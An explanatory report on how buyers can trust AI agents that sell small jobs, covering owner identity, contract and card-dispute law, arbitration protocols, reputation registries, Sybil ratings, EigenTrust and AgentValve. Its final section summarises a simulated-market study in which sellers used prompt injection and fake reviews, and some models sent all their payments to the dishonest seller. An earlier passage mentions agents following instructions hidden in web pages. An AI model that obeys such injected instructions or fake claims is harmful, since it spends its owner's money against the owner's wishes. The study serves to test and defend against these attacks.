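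Academic designs tie the agent to a person more directly. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) combines fingerprints of an agent's model and behaviour with a key and a time-limited delegation from a human owner. The delegation makes it harder for the owner to deny responsibility, and renaming the agent doesn't help the owner avoid it if buyers insist on seeing who is behind the new name. But the owner may use a shell company or a stolen identity, live abroad, or have no money.

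### What the law says

US law already allows software to bind its owner to a contract. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of or reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act provides that a contract isn't invalid solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. In both statutes, the parties to the contract are the people or organisations behind the software.

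The statutes leave hard cases, such as an agent misreading its instructions, largely to general contract and agency law. A signed mandate would show a court what the owner had authorised, but an owner who led the other side to believe the agent had wider authority can sometimes be liable for more.

Countries may also adopt the UN trade law commission's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). It attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

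A Canadian case shows how a tribunal may treat an owner who blames the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The tribunal could hold the airline liable because the chatbot's owner was known.

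In the US, the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, which implements it, give cardholders different rights for complaints about authorisation than for complaints about performance.

| Complaint about a credit card charge | Main federal rule | Effect in the $20 job |
|---|---|---|
| The cardholder didn't authorise it | The cardholder owes at most $50, but a user with actual, implied or apparent authority is not unauthorised | A valid mandate makes this complaint hard to win |
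| The seller didn't deliver as agreed | The cardholder must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the statement, and the issuer must resolve the complaint within two billing cycles and at most 90 days | Covers a missing file, but not the quality of work the cardholder has accepted |
| The work was bad | The cardholder can generally raise the complaint against the issuer if the charge was over $50, the seller was in the same state or within 100 miles, and the cardholder first tried to settle with the seller | A $20 charge is too small |

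The last two rights cover consumer credit, so a company paying to have a business dataset cleaned may lack them. None of the three applies to an x402 payment in USDC, which involves no credit card. Card networks have their own dispute rules, which may give buyers more protection than the statute.

Regulation Z defines unauthorised use as use by a person without authority. That leaves some doubt about whether a charge is unauthorised when the cardholder's own agent makes it after misreading an instruction or following one hidden in a web page. The cardholder gave the agent access but never wanted the purchase.

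### Agreeing on terms and an arbitrator

A contract is easier to enforce if both sides can show which terms they accepted. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association launched the Legal Context Protocol with the technology company Integra Ledger and other companies. According to the association's *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026), the protocol lets agents find and verify legal terms, consent and arrangements for resolving disputes.

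PYMNTS illustrates the need for this with a consumer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent could choose a nonrefundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip into several charges, all within the budget. The consumer approved the total but not necessarily these choices. The protocol records the terms the merchant offered and those the agent accepted, and holds expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

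In the $20 job, the seller's terms might name an arbitrator, give the buyer seven days to complain and require the seller to fill at least 98 percent of the missing postcodes. The arbitrator could then measure the file against that figure instead of guessing what the parties meant by "clean". The protocol's backers present it as an addition to existing payment systems. David Fisher, Integra Ledger's chief executive, argues in The Paypers' *AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol* that the legal side has fallen behind payments for agents.

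Cost is the main obstacle to resolving disputes over small jobs. If an arbitrator charged $200 an hour and spent half an hour on a dispute over a $20 job, the ruling would cost five times the price of the job. A cheated buyer would give up, and liability would do little to deter a seller that expected this, even if everyone knew its owner. Small claims become worth pursuing when one organisation can combine them. A payment network that found 1,000 similar complaints against one owner could investigate once and recover $20,000.

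A buyer who wins in arbitration will collect only if the arbitrator controls a deposit or a court can reach the owner. US courts generally enforce arbitration awards, so a known owner with assets in the country can't simply ignore one.

### The privacy cost of naming owners

If every agent had to reveal its owner, sellers could learn a lot from routine purchases. A law firm that ordered checks on a list of companies might reveal a planned merger. Sellers could also charge rich owners more.

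Verifiable Intent and AP2 limit this through selective disclosure, which lets an agent reveal parts of a signed record and hide the rest. The seller needs to see the order and its limits, while the payment company needs the payment details. If the owner puts the $25 limit only in the payment mandate, the seller never has to see it.

AP2 also guards against somebody guessing a purchase from its hash. If identical orders always produced identical signed checkouts, an observer could place the same order, compare the hashes and learn what the owner had bought. AP2 therefore requires a signature method that produces a different signature each time. This excludes Ed25519, which the four receipt drafts described earlier use.

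These measures hide details but may still reveal patterns. The device key in Verifiable Intent's identity layer lasts about a year, so sellers that compared their records could link purchases signed with the same key. They could then use names and card details in one seller's records to identify the owner in the other sellers' records.

In *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, Acharya (2025) proposes hiding the owner's limits with zero-knowledge proofs, as Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández do. A program on a blockchain would check the proof before releasing any money. Acharya analyses the design's security qualitatively and doesn't report measurements from a working system.

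An owner may not need to give a name. A later draft of Proof's *x401* lets a site ask for one fact about the owner, such as that they are a real person or live in a particular country. That may be enough to keep out some unwanted agents, but a cheated buyer can't sue an owner when that fact is all they know.

An identity provider could keep the owner's name secret until an arbitrator ruled against the agent. Sellers wouldn't know the owner's name but would know that the owner could be reached. However, the provider would hold a valuable list of who owned which agents, and both sides would have to trust it to protect the list and to release a name when it should. Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier gives stronger privacy because even the intermediary can't connect an identifier to its holder, but this also means the intermediary can't help a buyer find the owner.

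A seller that wants complete anonymity can offer a deposit instead. At the 10 percent annual cost used earlier, locking up the required deposit for 30 days would cost the seller 16 cents if buyers could prove 90 percent of cheating, and 49 cents if they could prove only 30 percent.

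## Reputation scores computed from receipts

A seller that can't afford a deposit and won't name its owner may still have a record of good work. Receipts can make that record more believable, so some researchers want to use receipts to compute reputation scores, not to replace the scores. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends that every rating of an agent refer to something others can verify, such as a completed x402 payment.

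### When the seller pays itself

When ratings are free, anyone can rate a seller, including people who never hired it. If each rating must refer to a payment, later buyers can check that the reviewer's account sent the seller, say, $20 and that no other rating uses the same payment. A rival would then have to pay the seller $20 for a job before posting a false complaint.

The seller's owner can still produce false praise cheaply by opening a second account and using it to hire the seller. The $20 moves between the owner's accounts, so the owner can reuse it for the next rating. As with XAIP receipts, the signatures show that two keys were used, but one person may hold both.

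An owner who fakes a record loses only the fees. Recording a rating on Base costs a median of 0.27 cents. In x402, the facilitator pays the blockchain's fee, so the owner pays no fee on a payment unless the facilitator charges one. An escrow that keeps a percentage of each payment costs the owner much more. The table shows what an owner would lose by faking a record of 400 jobs at $20 each. The escrow percentages are illustrative.

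| Kind of rating | Lost per rating | Lost on 400 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Free rating | 0.27 cents | $1.08 |
| Rating with a direct payment, no facilitator charge | 0.27 cents | $1.08 |
| Rating with a payment through a 1% escrow | 20.27 cents | $81 |
| Rating with a payment through a 5% escrow | $1.00 | $401 |

With a 5 percent escrow fee, faking 20 paid ratings would cost the owner $20, as much as the owner could steal from one buyer that required that many. But if five buyers paid before the first one complained, the owner would collect $100, and buyers would have to require 100 ratings to prevent a profit. Honest sellers also pay the fee. On a $20 sale, a 5 percent fee takes half of an honest seller's profit, and a 10 percent fee would take all of it.

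The fee must also go to someone other than the owner, because an owner that controlled the escrow, or was paid to evaluate its own jobs, would get some of the money back.

Circular payments already appear in blockchain records. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, examined 432,913 x402 payments that went through one program on Base, using data to 1 September 2026. The payments totalled $130,171, of which $103,687 moved on 4 December 2025. That day, $9,997 passed through a chain of accounts that split it in half at each step. At least 42 percent of the day's volume was the same money counted repeatedly. The records don't show why anyone did this, but a reputation score based on payment volume would have counted every transfer.

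### ERC-8004's three registries

ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard for registering agents, defines three registries for each blockchain that uses it:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number, in the form of a token that its owner can transfer. The token can point to a file that describes the agent's services and how to reach them.
- The reputation registry stores ratings. A rating consists of a number and two optional labels, such as "uptime". The reviewer may link to a file with proof of payment, but the registry neither requires this nor checks it.
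- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as a repeated computation, a proof of computation or a hardware attestation.

The reputation registry doesn't let an agent's owner or authorised operators rate the agent. This rule applies to accounts, not people, so an owner can get around it by using another account. An owner can also sell an agent's identity, and the ratings go with it because they are attached to the agent's number. A buyer planning a fraud could therefore acquire a good record without building one.

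The standard's designers deliberately left scoring to others. The registry can calculate an average, but whoever requests it has to choose which reviewers to include, and the specification warns that including everyone exposes the average to Sybil attacks. The designers expect separate services to assess the reviewers, but according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, those services don't exist yet.

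A plain average is also very easy to move, because the registry accepts numbers as large as 10^38. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating can change the average to any target τ if its value is

(*n* + 1)τ − *nm*

If the seller in the $20 job has 400 ratings that average 98, a rival could lower the average to 50 with a single rating of −19,150.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but a seller could still inflate its score with many ratings of 100. A seller with ten ratings averaging 60 could raise its average to 90 by adding 30 ratings of 100, which would cost 8 cents on Base. Using the median instead of the average would help more, since fake ratings would have to make up about half the total to control it. Even so, the most-rated agent in the study had only 1,552 ratings, and matching that would cost about $4 on Base.

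### What the ratings contained

The researchers collected every event from the identity and reputation registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the start of each until 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry in use on any of the three chains.

To look for Sybil identities, the researchers traced where each reviewer's account got its first money. A new account needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it some. They flagged all reviewers whose accounts led back to the same original funder. They linked accounts across the three blockchains the same way, and excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs on a blockchain).

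| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
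| Ratings with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

A shared funder is only circumstantial evidence. A cryptocurrency exchange may be the first to send money to thousands of unrelated customers, while a careful cheat can fund each account from a different source. The flagged shares could therefore be too high or too low.

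Some groups of accounts are harder to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's ratings, and 73 percent of them were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The flagging rule ignores funders that are smart contracts, so it would not have linked these accounts through that contract.

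Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The researchers think automated programs explain the largest groups better than independent reviewers do.

On Base, only 669 ratings, about 0.5 percent of the total, identified an x402 payment as proof of payment. All but one of those payments went into the escrow of a system called the Agent Commerce Protocol. That escrow pays sellers at addresses that don't match the wallets agents declare under ERC-8004, so even these proofs don't show that the rated agent received the money.

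Reviewers might have paid without attaching the proof, so the researchers also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2 percent had, and they wrote 5.1 percent of the ratings. The other reviewers could not have bought anything on Base through x402 in USDC during the study.

The ratings also measured different things. Of 764 ratings above 100 on Base, 730 were revenue figures. In a plain average, an agent that reported $1,600 in revenue would look 16 times as good as one with a perfect score of 100. For the 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between their scores on the two blockchains. An agent should have similar standing on both if the ratings reflected the quality of its work.

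There was little money to steal from these agents' customers. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could identify, the median agent had received 70 cents, which is still 259 times the cost of a rating. The study doesn't show whether anyone lost money by relying on a fake score.

The identity registry has continued to grow. Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026, including 324,450 on BNB Smart Chain, more than three times as many as in May. They describe the identity and reputation registries as the two with blockchain activity, so the validation registry still seems to have been idle. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites a count of more than 550,000 identities by October.

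These totals are a poor measure of how many agents do any work. On BNB Smart Chain, accounts registered an average of 1.2 agents each, which Shen and colleagues consider consistent with people opening many accounts to collect free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 accounts registered an average of 33.5 agents each.

### EigenTrust

A score can resist fake reviewers by giving more weight to reviewers who are themselves trusted. EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina proposed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, does this by starting from a few participants that everyone agrees to trust. Each participant divides its trust among the others according to how well they have served it. The score of participant *j* is then

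*t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ + *ap*ⱼ

Here *c*ᵢⱼ is the share of participant *i*'s trust that goes to *j*, and *p*ⱼ is *j*'s share of the trust the system gives out at the start, which is zero for everyone outside the pre-trusted group. The constant *a* sets how much the pre-trusted group counts. The calculation repeats until the scores stop changing.

Suppose *a* is 0.2 and there is one pre-trusted buyer, which gives 90 percent of its trust to an honest seller and 10 percent to a seller in a ring of Sybil identities. The honest seller gives all its trust back to the buyer, while the ring's members trust only one another. The buyer then scores 47 percent, the honest seller 34 percent and the whole ring 19 percent.

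Adding identities doesn't raise the ring's total, so 10,000 members would share the same 19 percent. If the buyer had given the ring no trust, the ring's score would have been zero however much its members praised one another. But the ring gains by keeping trust among its members. If they had passed it back to the buyer, as the honest seller did, the ring's score would have been only 4 percent.

EigenTrust depends on somebody choosing honest participants to start from, and on those participants rarely trusting a cheat. Its scores are also relative, so a buyer can't tell from a score of 19 percent whether it can safely pay the seller $20 or $2,000.

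### Small honest jobs before a large fraud

A seller can build a good reputation through real work, without fake reviewers, and then use it to commit fraud. For example, it could complete 100 jobs at $1 each, making $10 in total profit, then take $2,000 for a large job and disappear. Proof of payment and Sybil filters would not detect the scheme, because all 100 receipts would be genuine and come from independent buyers.

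Weighting each rating by the size of the job makes it harder for a seller to use good ratings from small jobs to win a large one. If a seller's past jobs total only $100, a buyer with a $2,000 job can see from the record that the seller has never handled anything close to that amount.

The seller could respond by stealing smaller amounts from many buyers. With a good record of $20 jobs, it could accept 100 more at once and take the $2,000 without doing the work. Each buyer would still see a good record, because the receipts describe only finished jobs. To avoid this, buyers would need to know how much unfinished work the seller had accepted from others.

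### AgentValve

AgentValve keeps track of this by turning trust into a limited amount of credit. Each agent can extend a link to another agent, with a dollar limit on it. In the $20 job, a payment would work as follows:

1. The buyer's software looks for a path of links to the seller. For example, the buyer may trust a data company that trusts the seller. It can combine several paths if no single one has a high enough limit.
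2. A program on a blockchain checks that the links have $20 of unused credit. It sends the $20 to the seller and reserves that much credit on every link in the path, so no other payment can use it.
3. If the buyer is satisfied, the program releases the reserved credit and adds $20 to a direct link from the buyer to the seller.
4. If the buyer reports bad work, the program permanently removes the reserved credit from every link in the path.
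5. If the buyer gives no feedback before a deadline, the program releases the credit without adding any.

AgentValve doesn't return a cheated buyer's money. It limits how much honest agents can lose in total. Any path from an honest buyer to a dishonest seller must include at least one link from an honest agent to a dishonest one, and each payment uses up credit on that link while its outcome is unsettled. Zhang and colleagues prove that

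*F* ≤ *C*

where *F* is the most that honest agents can lose at a given moment, counting both unsettled payments and any others the system could still allow. *C* is the total credit on links from honest agents to dishonest ones. If honest agents have extended two links of $10 each to a Sybil ring, the ring can take at most $20 from them, even if it has 10,000 members with million-dollar links to one another. Paying itself doesn't help the ring either, because those payments only add credit inside it.

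A new seller has no incoming links, but it can buy one from a TrustRoot, an agent the designers assume is honest. The seller pays a nonrefundable fee equal to the credit it receives, so it would pay $20 to become eligible for one $20 job at a time. A thief that paid this fee and stole one payment would break even. The fee is close to the $19 that a new name had to cost in the earlier calculation. An honest newcomer would need ten jobs at $2 profit each to earn back the fee.

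A patient thief can still profit, because satisfied buyers add credit. A seller that completed 100 jobs at $1 each could gain up to $100 of credit and eventually steal that much, ten times its honest profit on those jobs, but it could not use that record to steal $2,000.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, which they built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They treated five parts of the network as dishonest, one at a time, and added up to 10,000 fake identities to each. The possible loss stayed the same under the prototype but rose to 10,000 times the original amount under two simpler scores, one based on the number of positive ratings and the other on the value of the jobs. They had set up the simpler scores so that every fake identity added the same amount, so the test mainly confirms that the prototype obeys the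 proven limit.

Limiting credit also blocks honest payments. The researchers sampled 100 possible payments of up to about $12 in the same network. The loosest settings they tested allowed only half, and for 44 of the payments no combination of paths had enough credit. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, the loosest settings allowed every sampled payment. AgentValve may therefore work much better in a mature market than in a new one, where buyers have the least other information.

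A payment over a direct link cost between 4 and 21 cents at the Ethereum prices Zhang and colleagues used, and payments over longer paths cost more. At 21 cents, the payment would take about a tenth of the profit on the $20 job.

Dishonest buyers can also destroy credit between honest agents by falsely reporting bad work. AgentValve limits this by giving a buyer a path into the honest network only after it has paid honest sellers, except for a first purchase that a TrustRoot supports. If paths can have at most six links, a dishonest buyer can destroy at most $5 of credit between honest agents for each dollar it has paid honest sellers. The buyer's net spending may be lower, because a later refund doesn't remove the credit that the payment created.

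The limit on losses applies at any one moment, not over the system's whole life, and new links and positive feedback can raise the limit. If a buyer doesn't notice bad work before the deadline, the program releases the credit and the seller can cheat again. The adviser on a five-year lease could keep cheating this way for years before anyone discovered its advice was bad. A longer deadline would help, but it would also tie up honest agents' credit for longer.

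Like EigenTrust, AgentValve starts from participants whom somebody already trusts. If a TrustRoot is dishonest, or honest agents extend credit carelessly, the limit still exists but may be too high to protect anyone. Neither system can create trust from receipts alone in a market made up entirely of strangers.

### How buyer agents respond to claimed reputations

A good score helps only if the buyer's agent uses it. Microsoft researchers used Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market they released in November 2025, to test how agents respond to false claims. Customer agents chose among businesses such as restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses claimed awards they hadn't won, cited invented reviews or warned customers about the dangers of their competitors. Others used prompt injection, putting instructions to the customer's language model in their descriptions.

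Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these manipulations. Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable only to the strongest prompt injection. GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent all their payments to the dishonest business when it used prompt injection. The two smaller models also paid it more when it used fake credentials or reviews. Newer models may be harder to fool, but an owner trying to save money on a $20 purchase might well choose a small model.

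The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave fast replies an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as that of better quality. A seller with an excellent record would gain little from it if a worse seller answered first.

Agents may use even accurate records badly, as the models in the CoopEval experiments did. The buyer's owner can therefore leave less of the decision to the language model. An ordinary program could check the signatures on credentials and ratings, calculate the score, and remove sellers below a set threshold before the model reads any offers. An unsigned claim to 50,000 happy customers would not affect this step, though it could still sway the model's choice among the remaining sellers.
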